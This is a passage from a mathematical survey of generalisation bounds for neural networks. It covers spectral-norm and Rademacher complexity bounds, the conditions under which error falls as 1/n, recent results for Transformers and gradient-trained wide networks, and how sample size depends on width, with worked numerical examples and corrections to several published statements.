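Even if the leading term fell as 1/n, the whole bound would not, because the confidence term is of order 1/√n for any network. At δ = 0.01 and a million examples, the confidence term is 0.0049. A leading term that was 0.1 at 10,000 examples and fell as 1/n would be 0.001 at a million, about a fifth of the confidence term.

The confidence term reflects real sampling error. If a classifier is chosen before the data arrive and has true error rate p, its measured error rate typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.003 at p = 0.1 and n = 10,000. For a given n, this deviation becomes much smaller only when p is close to zero, and true 1/n rates rely on this kind of small variance.

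### Which factors can change with n

The 1/√n rate applies to a fixed class, where the norms and margin stay constant as the sample grows. In practice, people train a new network for each sample size, and most of the quantities in the bound can change.

| Quantity | How it enters | What can happen as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Input norms | B̄ | Settles if the expected squared norm is finite |
| Margin | 1/γ | Can shrink if a larger sample contains more hard examples |
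| Spectral norms | Their product | Can grow if fitting more data needs larger weights |
| (2,1) ratios | Inside R_A, with exponents 2/3 and 3/2 | Can grow with width or with distance from the reference matrices |
| Width | ln(2W) | Rises from 7.6 to 9.9 between W = 1,000 and 10,000 |
| Sample size | ln n | Rises from 9.2 to 13.8 between n = 10,000 and a million |

If R_A/γ grows as n^q, the leading term scales as n^(q − 1/2), so it stays constant when q = 1/2. In the numerical example, if R_A/γ rose from 10 to 20 as n rose from 10,000 to 40,000, the term would stay at 0.1. The theorem would still be correct, but it would not explain why more data helps. Only measurements on trained networks can show how R_A/γ changes in practice.

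The bound depends on width more strongly than through log W alone. The (2,1) ratio of a random Gaussian layer is about W/2, so doubling the width of every layer doubles R_A. If the width doubles each time the data quadruple, the leading term therefore does not improve as long as the weights stay close to random and the reference matrices are zero. Ledent and colleagues note that using the initial weights as reference matrices improves the bound when networks stay close to initialisation, especially if training changes only a few weights.

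Depth can also cancel the gain from more data. With zero reference matrices, R_A is at least L^(3/2) times the product of spectral norms. Golowich and colleagues point out that the leading term is therefore at least √(L³/n), even if B times that product, divided by γ, equals 1. For a million examples, this lower bound reaches 1 at a depth of 100 layers.

### A lower bound from linear functions

The upper bound might have the wrong dependence on the data norm or on n. Theorem 3.4 of Bartlett and colleagues rules out a faster rate for the class of all ReLU networks with a single output whose spectral norms have a product of at most r. All layers except the output must have at least two units. In the paper's printed form, the theorem gives a lower bound of c · ‖X‖_F · r on the Rademacher complexity, for a universal constant c > 0. But the paper's definition of Rademacher complexity includes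 a division by n, which the last lines of the proof leave out. The consistent statement is

Rad ≥ c · ‖X‖_F · r/n.

The printed version cannot be right under that definition. For unit inputs and r = 1, every output lies between −1 and 1, so the complexity is at most 1, but c · ‖X‖_F = c√n grows without limit. The printed version is correct under Telgarsky's definition, which does not divide the signed sum by n.

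The proof shows that the class contains many linear functions. Take x ↦ ⟨a, x⟩ and build a ReLU network that computes it.

1. The first layer has two active neurons, which compute ⟨a, x⟩ and −⟨a, x⟩. After the ReLU, one holds the positive part of ⟨a, x⟩ and the other the size of its negative part. If ⟨a, x⟩ = −3, the two values are 0 and 3.
2. Each middle layer copies the two values, which are never negative, so the ReLU leaves them alone.
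3. The last layer subtracts the second value from the first, which gives 0 − 3 = −3.

The first matrix has spectral norm √2 · ‖a‖, each middle one has norm 1, and the last has norm √2. Their product is 2‖a‖, so the class contains every linear function with ‖a‖ ≤ r/2. The complexity of those linear functions is r/2 times the expected length of s₁x₁ + ⋯ + sₙxₙ, divided by n. By the Khintchine–Kahane inequality, that expected length is at least a constant times ‖X‖_F, and the constant can be 1/√2. Hence

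Rad ≥ r · ‖X‖_F/(2√2 · n) ≈ 0.35 · r · B̄/√n.

For r = 10 and unit inputs, the bound is 0.035 at 10,000 examples and 0.018 at 40,000, and it holds for every sample. Golowich and colleagues prove a related lower bound with an explicit factor of 1/√n, for a worst-case choice of inputs and loss.

The lower bound involves the product of the spectral norms, not the spectral norm of the product matrix A_L ⋯ A₁. To see why, suppose the first layer maps a number x to (x, −x) and the second adds its two inputs. The product of the two matrices is zero, but with a ReLU in between the network computes |x|.

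Theorem 3.4 does not show that the (2,1) correction in R_A is necessary. For the networks in the proof, R_A is about 6.8 · ‖a‖ with two layers and 116 · ‖a‖ with ten, although networks of both depths represent the same linear functions with the same complexity. The upper and lower bounds therefore have the same dependence on ‖X‖_F/n at a fixed small depth, up to logarithms, but the upper bound becomes looser as depth increases.

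### Output scale and bounded losses

Nong and Ledent object that lower bounds of this type reflect the scale of the network's output more than the complexity of the class. They add that such bounds do not address networks with spectral norms of order 1 or bounded losses. Theorem 3.4 does concern raw scores, which grow in proportion to r. With 10,000 unit inputs and r = 1,000, it gives a complexity of at least 3.5, but the complexity of losses between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1/2. Multiplying all scores by 100 raises the lower bound a hundredfold without changing any predictions.

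The number of parameters can limit the complexity of the losses even when the norms do not. For linear scores of d input coordinates, the ramp losses have complexity of order at most √(d/n), however large the weights. The lower bound is therefore no reason to think that test error must grow with the product of spectral norms. Telgarsky also finds the known lower bounds unimpressive, since the best of them amount to writing a linear function as a deep network.

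A calculation with a bounded loss and weights of norm 1 shows that the objection does not affect the rate in n. The inputs are n orthogonal vectors of length 1, all with label +1, and the scores are linear, ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖ ≤ 1. The score serves as the margin, and γ = 1. To match a pattern of random signs, w should lower the loss on the examples with sign −1, about n/2 of them. The best choice gives each of these a score of about √(2/n), which lowers its loss by the same amount. The signed sum gains about (n/2) · √(2/n) = √(n/2), and dividing by n gives a complexity of about 0.71/√n, or 0.0071 for 10,000 examples and 0.0035 for 40,000. ReLU networks whose spectral norms have a product of 2 include all these functions, so small norms and a bounded loss are not enough to bring the complexity of the class down to order 1/n.

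## When the error can fall as 1/n

The sampling error on 10,000 examples is about 0.003 for a fixed classifier with a true error rate of 0.1. If a fixed classifier makes no mistakes on the sample, its true error rate is probably far smaller than 0.003. A classifier with true error p gets all 10,000 examples right with probability (1 − p)^10,000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.0003. So the 95% upper bound on the true error is about 0.0003, and for n examples it is about ln(20)/n, or 3/n. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on the number of observed mistakes, and at the same confidence it is 0.012, forty times as large. Quadrupling the data halves the sampling error of 0.003 but cuts the no-mistakes bound to a quarter.

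The reason is that a small loss has a small variance. If a loss z lies between 0 and 1, then z² ≤ z, so its variance is at most its mean. Write q for the expected loss of a fixed function, q̂ for its average loss on the sample, and x for ln(1/δ). Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

q ≤ q̂ + √(2qx/n) + x/(3n).

With q̂ = 0, this solves to q ≤ 2.63·x/n. With q̂ = 0.1, the square root dominates and the rate is 1/√n again. Since √(2qx/n) ≤ q/K + Kx/(2n) for any K > 1, the inequality also implies

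q ≤ (K/(K − 1)) · ( q̂ + (K/2 + 1/3)·x/n ).

Many published 1/n bounds have this second form, which multiplies the training loss by a factor slightly above 1. If the training loss is 0.1 and K = 101, that factor adds 0.001 to the bound however large n is. The 1/n term therefore describes the whole error only when the training loss is close to zero.

### Local Rademacher complexity

Training picks a function from a class, so the variance argument has to hold for many functions at once. In *Local Rademacher complexities*, Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) observe that the complexity of a whole class depends partly on functions with large losses, which training is unlikely to pick. They therefore measure complexity only among functions of small variance.

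A simplified calculation shows how this improves the rate. Suppose some function in the class has zero loss, and the functions with expected loss at most r have complexity √(rD/n), as in a class with D parameters if we ignore constants and logarithms. Let D = 10 and n = 10,000. With r = 1 the complexity is 0.032, so the trained function has expected loss of at most about 0.032. Now only functions with expected loss up to 0.032 matter, and their complexity is √(0.032 · 0.001) = 0.0056. Repeating this step gives 0.0024, then 0.0015, and the values converge to D/n = 0.001. This limit is the fixed point r*, the radius at which the local complexity equals r.

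The theorem of Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson makes this rigorous for functions f with values in an interval of length 1. It requires that the variance of each f be at most b times its expectation, for a constant b. It also requires an upper bound ψ(r) on b times the local complexity that grows no faster than √r. With r* the solution of ψ(r) = r, with probability at least 1 − e^(−x) every f in the class satisfies

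E[f] ≤ (K/(K − 1)) · (sample average of f) + 704·K·r*/b + x(11 + 26bK)/n.

For binary-valued functions of VC dimension d, the remainder is of order d·ln(n/d)/n. The constant 704 becomes 6 if we compute the local complexity on a slightly larger class that also contains every f scaled down towards zero. In the example above, with b = 1 and K = 2, this reduces the middle term from 1.4 to 0.012.

### The Bernstein condition

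When the best function f* in the class has expected loss q* > 0, the argument applied to the losses themselves gives excess loss of order √(q*·r*) + r*. For a fixed positive q* and r* of order 1/n, the first term is of order 1/√n. To do better, one applies the argument to differences in loss between f and f*. The variance requirement then becomes the Bernstein condition:

E[ (loss of f − loss of f*)² ] ≤ b · E[ loss of f − loss of f* ] for every f in the class.

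The condition requires that if f is nearly as good as f* on average, its losses nearly agree with those of f* on most examples. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) notes that this is immediate for bounded non-negative losses when the best loss is zero, and that it also holds for convex classes with squared loss. In the convex case, E[(f − f*)²] is at most the excess loss of f. The loss difference is (f − f*)(f + f* − 2y), and its second factor is at most 2 in size if predictions are always within 1 of the label, so the condition holds with b = 4.

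If the class is not convex, the worst-case excess loss can fall only as 1/√n. For example, suppose the class contains only the constant predictions 0 and 1, and the label is 1 with probability 0.505. The prediction 1 has the lower expected squared loss, by 0.01, but the two losses differ by 1 on every example, so the condition would require b ≥ 100. Among 10,000 labels, the share of ones has a standard deviation of 0.005, so it falls below one half in about 16% of samples. Training then picks the wrong constant, which makes the expected excess loss about 0.0016. At n = 40,000, a label probability of 0.5025 gives 0.0008, so four times the data halves the loss. Adding every constant between 0 and 1 makes the class convex. The trained prediction is then the sample mean, and its expected excess loss is about 0.25/n, or 0.000025 at n = 10,000.

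Networks with given norm limits do not generally form a convex class, because the average of two networks is not always a network of the same size. *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* (2022) describes the 2005 theory's reliance on the Bernstein condition as a limitation for such non-convex problems.

A weaker version gives intermediate rates. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) defines it by raising the expectation on the right-hand side to a power β between 0 and 1. In a class with D parameters, the functions with excess loss e then have complexity of about √(D·e^β/n), and setting this equal to e gives

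e = (D/n)^(1/(2 − β)).

The rate is 1/n at β = 1, n^(−2/3) at β = 1/2, and 1/√n as β approaches 0. If the entropy at radius u grows as (1/u)^p with p < 2, the same calculation, using the entropy integral up to the local radius, gives

e ≈ n^(−2/(4 − β(2 − p))).

*A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity* (2017) derives the best known rates of this kind for empirical risk minimisation, which picks the function with the lowest training loss. These rates are optimal when the class is convex, β = 1 and the loss is suitably curved.

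At p = 2, the exponent β drops out of the formula and the rate is 1/√n. The entropy integral from a cut-off of order C/√n up to the local radius √r is C times a logarithm, so shrinking r shrinks only the logarithm. The spectral covering bound has p = 2, so the Bernstein condition alone does not make the resulting error bound fall faster than 1/√n.

### Smooth losses and small training loss

Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, obtain a 1/n rate even for classes with p = 2, by using the shape of the loss. A loss is H-smooth if its slope changes at rate at most H. For a non-negative H-smooth loss φ they show that

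|φ′(t)| ≤ √(4H·φ(t)).

If the slope were larger, the loss would drop below zero before it could flatten out. So where the loss is small, it is also nearly flat, and differences between two functions' scores hardly change it.

Let R be the Rademacher complexity of the scores, taken for the worst possible sample. Among functions with training loss at most r, the losses have complexity of order √(Hr)·R, up to logarithms. This shrinks as √r even if the entropy of the class does not allow it, and the fixed point is r* = H·R². The full theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

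q ≤ q̂ + c₀ · [ √q̂ · ( √H·ln^1.5(n)·R + √(b₀·ln(1/δ)/n) ) + H·ln³(n)·R² + b₀·ln(1/δ)/n ],

where b₀ bounds the range of the loss and c₀ is a numerical constant below 10⁵. If R is of order 1/√n and the training loss is zero, everything that remains is of order 1/n, up to logarithms. If the training loss stays at a fixed positive value, the terms with √q̂ are of order 1/√n.

The ramp loss has corners, so it is not smooth. Srebro and colleagues replace it with a cosine curve, (1 + cos(πt/γ))/2 between margins 0 and γ, whose smoothness constant is π²/(2γ²). (The paper prints π²/(4γ²), which affects only constants.) For binary classifiers with one real-valued score, this gives a margin bound for any function class. If every training example has margin at least γ, the error rate is at most of order R²/γ² + 1/n, up to logarithmic factors.

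Inserting the spectral bound for R, which is B·R_A/√n without constants and logarithms, gives

Pr[ wrong class ] ≲ B²·R_A²/(γ²n).

This is the square of the leading term in the 2017 bound, except that B is now the largest norm of any possible input instead of the root mean square norm over the sample. The following values assume B·R_A/γ = 10 and ignore constants and logarithms.

| n | Leading term of the 2017 bound | Its square, for zero margin errors | Extra term if 1% of training margins are below γ |
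|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 40,000 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The last column is √0.01 times the 2017 term, so it falls as 1/√n and soon dominates. The omitted factors are also large. With c₀ = 10⁵ and the ln³(n) factor included, the term for zero margin errors drops below 1 only at about 170 billion examples.

The theorem uses worst-case complexity, and expected complexity cannot replace it for every smooth loss. Srebro and colleagues point to a matrix-completion problem in which the expected complexity is small but learning with squared loss fails. They suspect that the theorem does hold with expected complexity if the loss is also bounded or Lipschitz.

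### Why both premises are necessary

Srebro and colleagues also give examples in which dropping either the smoothness assumption or the small-loss assumption brings back the 1/√n rate. Both examples use linear predictors with weight norm at most 1 and let the number of input coordinates grow with n.

The following example shows why smoothness of the loss matters. Suppose there are 2n input coordinates and each input is drawn uniformly from the 2n unit coordinate vectors. Each has a fixed label, +a or −a, with signs that the learner does not know. With a = 1/√(2n), a weight vector of norm 1 predicts every label exactly, so the best loss is zero. (The paper uses a = 1/√n, which would require norm √2.) A sample of n examples reveals at most half of the signs. On each unseen input, if the signs are random, any prediction has an expected absolute error of at least a. The expected absolute loss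 is therefore at least a/2 = 1/(2√(2n)), or 0.0035 at n = 10,000. With squared loss, the expected error on each unseen input is at least a², so the lower bound is only 1/(4n), or 0.000025. The bounds differ because the squared loss is flat near zero and the absolute loss is not.

The example for the second premise uses squared loss and labels with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. With √n/σ coordinates, the excess loss of empirical risk minimisation is at least of order σ/√n. The Bernstein condition also holds here, at least for bounded losses, because the squared loss is smooth and strongly convex and the class is convex. A norm limit alone therefore cannot give a 1/n rate when the labels are noisy.

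A limit on the number of parameters can still help. Srebro and colleagues describe the excess loss of ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weight norm. For inputs of typical size B with d coordinates and noise level σ, this loss is of order B²/n while n is below B²/σ², then Bσ/√n until n reaches about d²σ²/B², and dσ²/n after that. With B = 10, σ = 0.1 and d = 100,000, the rate is 1/n up to 10,000 examples, 1/√n between 10,000 and a million, and 1/n again beyond a million. The rate measured over one range of n may therefore not hold over another.

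### Offset Rademacher complexity

Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, build localisation into the definition of complexity, so that nobody has to find a fixed point. For a set of vectors v and a constant c > 0, the offset Rademacher complexity is

E[ largest value of (1/n) · ( s₁v₁ − c·v₁² + ⋯ + sₙvₙ − c·vₙ² ) over all v in the set ].

The penalty grows quadratically with the size of v, while the signed sum grows only linearly, so a vector cannot produce the maximum just by having large entries.

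For a finite set of N vectors, the offset complexity is at most ln N/(2cn). The proof resembles that of Massart's lemma. For a multiplier t, the expected exponential of each coordinate's contribution is at most exp(t²vᵢ²/2 − t·c·vᵢ²), which equals 1 for every vᵢ when t = 2c. The expected sum of the N vectors' exponentials is therefore at most N, and taking logarithms and dividing by 2cn gives the bound. With n = 10,000 and c = 1, a million vectors have offset complexity of at most 0.0007, compared with 0.053 from Massart's lemma for vectors of norm 1. For all linear functions of d coordinates, with no limit on the weights, the offset complexity is exactly d/(4cn) if the sample inputs span the whole space.

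For squared loss, the quadratic penalty comes from the convexity of the class. If f̂ has the lowest training loss in a convex class, then any other member h has a training loss higher by at least the average of (f̂ − h)² over the sample. For bounded functions and labels, Liang and colleagues use this gap to bound the expected excess loss of f̂ by a constant times an offset complexity, without separately assuming the Bernstein condition.

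Without convexity, plain empirical risk minimisation loses this guarantee, and the theorem covers a two-step procedure instead. The procedure first finds the best function ĝ on the sample, then searches all weighted averages of ĝ with one other member of the class. The inequality holds for this procedure with a factor of 1/18. In the example with the constants 0 and 1, the second step finds the sample mean and removes the 1/√n error. Ordinary neural network training does not include this second step.

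The offset method also gives only a 1/√n rate, up to logarithms, at p = 2, where the entropy at radius u is C²/u². A cover of radius g contributes order C²/(g²n) to the bound, and the finer radii contribute the entropy integral, which is of order C/√n up to logarithms. Increasing g reduces the first contribution but not the second.

### A 2026 bound for Transformers

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, apply offset complexity to Transformers, networks whose attention layers combine the elements of a sequence with weights computed from the input. Their main bound uses a single cover. Writing ε for its radius, measured in sup-norm over the sample, and N(ε) for the expected covering number, they state

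expected excess loss ≤ (2M/n) · (1 + ln N(ε)) + 8κε + (excess loss of the best network in the class).

For one layer with one attention head, M is 2κ times the sum of two terms, where κ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The first term is a bound on the target function. The second is the product of the norm of the readout vector, the spectral norms of two weight matrices, the Lipschitz constant of the activation and the spectral norm of the input matrix. For several layers with normalisation, only the readout norm and the target bound remain in M, and the other norms enter through N(ε).

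The prefactor 1/n does not determine the rate, because ε must also shrink. With entropy C²/ε², the bound is smallest at ε = (MC²/(2κn))^(1/3), where it equals, apart from the last term,

2M/n + 12κ · ( MC²/(2κn) )^(1/3).

For κ = C = 1 and M = 2, this is about 0.56 at n = 10,000 and 0.12 at n = 1,000,000. It falls as n^(−1/3), which is slower than the 1/√n that chaining gives without an offset term.

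The paper's norm-based theorem has the form (4κ(B₀ + B_w)/n) · (1 + ln(G³/ε²)) + 8κε, where B₀ bounds the target, B_w bounds the readout norm and G collects norms of the layers. With ε = 1/n this would fall as (ln n)/n. But the covering lemmas behind it bound the logarithm of the covering number by a constant over ε², and the proof minimises a sum of such logarithms. G³/ε² is therefore already a logarithm of the covering number, and the proof does not justify taking a second one. For G³ = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the bracket is about 17 as printed and about 10 million without the extra logarithm. The corrected bound falls as n^(−1/3) when ε is chosen to minimise it.

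The rank-based theorem avoids this problem. It assumes an entropy of order r·ln(1/ε) for matrices of rank r, so setting ε = 1/n gives an error of order (ln n)/n. However, the constants in that assumption probably have to grow with width. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 10 has 19,900 free parameters, and a cover that is accurate on many inputs must account for all of them.

Every theorem in the paper also relies on the premise that the excess loss lies between 0 and M, which already implies a Bernstein condition with b = M. The proof also averages each loss difference over the labels for a given input, which removes the label noise. This step isn't specific to Transformers. Applied to the constant functions 0 and 1 with nearly balanced labels, it would give an excess loss of order 1/n, but the true worst case is about 0.16/√n. The argument is sound when the labels are noiseless and the best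 network has the lowest possible loss at every input. Otherwise, the 1/n factor needs an additional condition.

### Rates by entropy and loss

The table compares the rates, up to logarithms, for losses with a bounded slope. The last column is the single-cover offset bound, which gives n^(−1/(1 + p)) when the entropy is (1/u)^p.

| Entropy at radius u | No further condition | Bernstein condition, β = 1 | Smooth loss, zero training loss | Single-cover offset bound |
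|---|---|---|---|---|
| D·ln(1/u) | √(D/n) | D/n | D/n | D/n |
| 1/u | n^(−1/2) | n^(−2/3) | 1/n | n^(−1/2) |
| 1/u² | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 1/n | n^(−1/3) |
| 1/u⁴ | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/5) |

Spectral-norm classes belong in the third row, where the error falls as 1/n only when the loss is smooth and the training loss is near zero. A network with finitely many weights also meets the condition in the first row, with D equal to the number of weights, but D/n is small only when there are far more examples than weights.

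### Networks trained by gradient descent

Some recent results obtain fast rates by analysing the training algorithm for very wide networks whose weights move little from their random starting values. Near those values, the network's output is almost linear in the weights, with the gradients at initialisation as features. The inner product of these gradients at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

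Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, treat two-class problems with logistic loss and inputs of length 1. They assume NTK separability, which means that some unit-length direction in weight space classifies every training example through the gradient features with margin at least γ₀. This margin belongs to the linearised model at initialisation and is not the margin γ of the trained network. The test loss, averaged over the training steps, is then of order

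L⁶/(γ₀²·n), up to logarithms.

The proof uses the smooth-loss bound of Srebro and colleagues. When the step size times the number of steps is of order n, gradient descent reaches a training loss of order 1/n while moving about 1/γ₀ from its starting point, up to logarithms and factors of depth. The networks within this distance have complexity of order 1/(γ₀√n), up to similar factors. Because the logistic loss is smooth and the training loss is near zero, the bound depends on the square of this complexity, which is of order 1/(γ₀²n) up to such factors. Earlier work on deep ReLU networks gave a bound of L^1.5/(γ₀√n), and earlier 1/n results for deep networks required smooth activations and had a factor exponential in depth.

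The theorem needs very wide networks, with width of order n³·L¹⁶·d/γ₀⁸, where d is the input dimension. For n = 10,000, L = 2, d = 100 and γ₀ = 1, this is about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ neurons per layer before constants and logarithms. The paper's comparison table lists only L¹⁶/γ₀⁸, which is enough for the training-loss result but not for the 1/n test-loss theorem.

Li, Guo and colleagues also trained two-layer networks of width 128 on a synthetic task in which the label depends on two of d coordinates. The theory predicts an error of order d²/n, and they measured about 0.15·d²/n. When they varied n, they kept d = 6, so there were only 64 possible inputs. With so few inputs, a 1/n decline is weak evidence for the theory of wide networks.

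Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, consider regression with squared loss and smooth bounded activations such as tanh. The labels may be noisy. They show that a wide network trained by gradient descent stays close to the corresponding kernel method, and so has the same excess loss:

n^(−2β/(2β + g)), up to logarithms, provided that 2β + g > 1.

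Here β measures how smooth the target function is relative to the kernel; it is not the Bernstein exponent. The number g, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the kernel's eigenvalues decay, and therefore how many directions the kernel can fit. The required width is of order d·n^((2β + 4)/(2β + g)), times a factor exponential in depth.

| Smoothness β | Capacity g | Rate | Width, as a power of n |
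|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | n^(−1/2) | n^2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | n^(−2/3) | n² |
| 1 | 1/2 | n^(−4/5) | n^2.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/n | n³ |

The first row assumes only that the target has bounded norm in the kernel's function space, and its rate matches the lower bound for linear predictors with noisy labels. The last row requires a kernel of essentially finite dimension, so the exact 1/n rate again comes from a limit on the number of directions, not from a norm. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example per step, reaches the same rates at a larger width, with 2β + 5 instead of 2β + 4 in the exponent.

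## Which weight norms are enough

The (2,1) correction in R_A can grow in proportion to the width, but the lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues contains only the product of the spectral norms. The lower bound therefore leaves open whether this dependence on width is necessary or comes from the covering proof. If the product alone were enough, a network could be arbitrarily wide without needing more data.

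Golowich and colleagues partly answered this question with a lower bound on Rademacher complexity that has an extra factor of √W for classes that limit only the spectral norms. But their construction needs networks with many outputs. It also concerns raw scores, so Nong and Ledent's objection about output scale applies to it.

### A wide network with small spectral norms

*The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) avoids both problems. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro study networks with one hidden layer and one output, x ↦ ⟨u, σ(Ax)⟩, where A has one row for each of the W hidden neurons. To keep the formulas short, let the output weights u have length at most 1, A have spectral norm at most r, and the inputs have length at most B.

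Their lower bound concerns the fat-shattering dimension, here with one threshold for all points. A class shatters m inputs at accuracy ε if, for every labelling, it can put the 1s at least ε above the threshold and the 0s at least ε below. If a class shatters m points, then some data distribution requires a sample of order m to learn to accuracy ε, even with a bounded loss. Linear functions of norm r can shatter at most r²B²/ε² points. Vardi and colleagues show that ReLU networks with the same spectral limit can shatter a constant times

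r²B²W/ε²

points, if the input dimension is large enough and this number exceeds a constant times W. The factor W means that no guarantee based on spectral norms alone can be independent of width.

The proof builds the networks explicitly.

1. Take m orthogonal inputs of length B, and assign to each a random pattern of W signs.
2. Choose A so that it sends each input with label 1 to δ times its sign pattern, and each input with label 0 to zero.
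3. Set every output weight to 1/√W. For an input with label 1, the ReLU keeps the roughly W/2 entries equal to δ and removes the rest, so the output is about δ√W/2. For an input with label 0, the output is 0.
4. A random W × m matrix of signs has spectral norm of about √W + √m, which makes the spectral norm of A about δ(√W + √m)/B. Setting this equal to r fixes δ.

With r = B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two outputs must differ by at least 0.2, which holds for m up to about 2.25·W. A network with 1,000 neurons can therefore fit any labelling of about 2,250 points, and one with 100,000 neurons can fit any labelling of about 225,000 at the same spectral norm. Linear functions of norm 1 can shatter at most 100 points at this accuracy.

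The ReLU is essential because without it the entries +δ and −δ would cancel in the output. Vardi and colleagues give the example of a W × W matrix whose entries are ±1/√W at random. Its spectral norm stays bounded as W grows, but taking the absolute value of every entry gives a matrix with spectral norm √W. So applying a function with Lipschitz constant 1 to each entry can greatly increase a matrix's spectral norm. The theorem covers activations with a kink at zero, including the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope β. For the leaky ReLU, the number of points is multiplied by (1 − β)².

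Other norms do depend on the width in this example. With 1,000 neurons, 2,250 points and every label equal to 1, A has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm about 19, and its transpose has (2,1) norm about 600.

Limiting the Frobenius norm is enough. If ‖A‖_F ≤ f and the activation has Lipschitz constant 1 and maps zero to zero, Vardi and colleagues show that the Rademacher complexity is at most ε once n reaches order f²B²/ε², up to factors of ln n. This sample size does not depend on the width or the input dimension. Gradient training also tends to limit the Frobenius norm. They cite earlier proofs that, with homogeneous activations and losses such as the logistic loss, gradient methods favour solutions with a small sum of squared weights. For one hidden layer, this means favouring a small value of ‖u‖·‖A‖_F.

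For inputs of a fixed dimension d, the Frobenius class can shatter at least about min(Wd, (fB/ε)·√d) points, up to logarithms. For small d, this lower bound is far below f²B²/ε². Vardi and colleagues left open whether a small d reduces the sample size needed for learning.

### Smooth activations

If the activation has no kink, spectral norms can be enough. Suppose each neuron squares its input. The network's output is then

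u₁⟨a₁, x⟩² + ⋯ + u_W⟨a_W, x⟩² = xᵀ(AᵀDA)x,

where a₁, …, a_W are the rows of A and D is the diagonal matrix with the entries of u. This is a linear function of the matrix xxᵀ, with weight matrix AᵀDA. The Frobenius norm of AᵀDA is at most ‖A‖_σ² · ‖u‖ ≤ r², and that of xxᵀ is at most B². The bound for linear functions therefore gives a complexity of at most r²B²/√n, and the number of neurons drops out.

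Vardi and colleagues extend this to any activation that equals a power series a₁z + a₂z² + ⋯ for |z| ≤ rB. The complexity is then at most

( |a₁|·rB + |a₂|·(rB)² + ⋯ ) / √n.

The bound never depends on width, but it becomes useless as the activation approaches the ReLU. One smooth approximation of the ReLU uses the error function with a steepness parameter t, and approaches the ReLU as t grows. For this activation, the sum in brackets is at most rB/2 + t(rB)²·exp((trB)²)/√π. With rB = 1, this is about 2.0 at t = 1, 62 at t = 2 and 13,700 at t = 3. The number of examples needed for a complexity of 0.1 rises from about 400 to 390,000 and then to 19 billion.

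For deeper networks, Vardi and colleagues prove a width-free spectral bound only when the activation is a power function. For a network with squaring activations, three hidden layers whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most r, and an output weight vector of length at most 1, the bound is r¹⁴B⁸/√n. The high powers are unavoidable because the network's outputs can be as large as r¹⁴B⁸.

### Convolutional layers

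A convolutional layer applies one filter to many patches of the input, so its weight matrix cannot contain the independent sign patterns that the lower bound uses. The spectral norm of this matrix is also at least the Euclidean length of the filter, so a spectral limit controls the filter directly. For a convolutional layer followed by a linear output layer, Vardi and colleagues show that

n ≥ 2·O·(rB/ε)²

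examples are enough for a complexity of ε. Here O is the largest number of patches that contain the same input coordinate. For 3 × 3 patches at every position of a 32 × 32 image, the layer has 900 neurons but O is only 9. Whether the factor O is necessary remained open in 2022.

If the network takes the largest value over all patches instead of a weighted sum, the required sample size gains a factor logarithmic in the width W. Building on a covering argument by Ledent and colleagues, Vardi and colleagues prove that order (rB/ε)²·ln W examples suffice, up to powers of ln n, and that the class can shatter a number of points of the same order. The proof of the lower bound places a single 1 in a large filter and uses its position to encode every label. Maximum pooling then reads one label from each input. With 2^p possible positions, the filter can encode p labels, so the number of points grows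 with the logarithm of the width.

### Limiting the Frobenius norm of one layer

In deeper ReLU networks, must every layer have a small Frobenius norm? Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, show that a limit on the first layer is enough, at a very high price. Let f ≥ 1 limit the Frobenius norm of the first layer and P ≥ 1 the product of the spectral norms of all the other layers, and let the inputs have length at most 1. For a universal constant c, the Rademacher complexity is at most ε once

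n ≥ (Pf/ε)^(c·P²f²/ε²).

This condition involves neither width nor depth, but the accuracy ε appears in the exponent. If P = f = c = 1, it requires 16 examples for ε = 0.5, about 3 × 10¹⁷ for ε = 0.2 and 10¹⁰⁰ for ε = 0.1. Solving for ε shows that the bound falls only about as fast as 1/√(ln n).

The proof starts by approximating the first layer with a low-rank matrix. A matrix with Frobenius norm f has at most f²/η² singular values larger than η, because their squares add up to at most f². Deleting the smaller ones changes the layer's output by at most η, and the later layers multiply this error by at most P. Setting η = ε/P keeps the network's error within ε, and the first layer then maps the input into a space of at most P²f²/ε² dimensions. The proof treats the rest of the network as an arbitrary P-Lipschitz function on that space. The metric entropy of all such functions is exponential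 in the dimension, as in Telgarsky's bound.

Magen and Shamir show that the exponential is necessary for classes that apply a suitable fixed Lipschitz function to Ax. They construct that function for the proof, and it is not a stack of ReLU layers, so the lower bound does not show that ordinary networks need so much data. For networks with one hidden layer, where the output is a weighted sum of activations, Vardi and colleagues show that order f²/ε² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. They conjectured in 2022 that the known upper bounds for deeper networks were all relatively loose.

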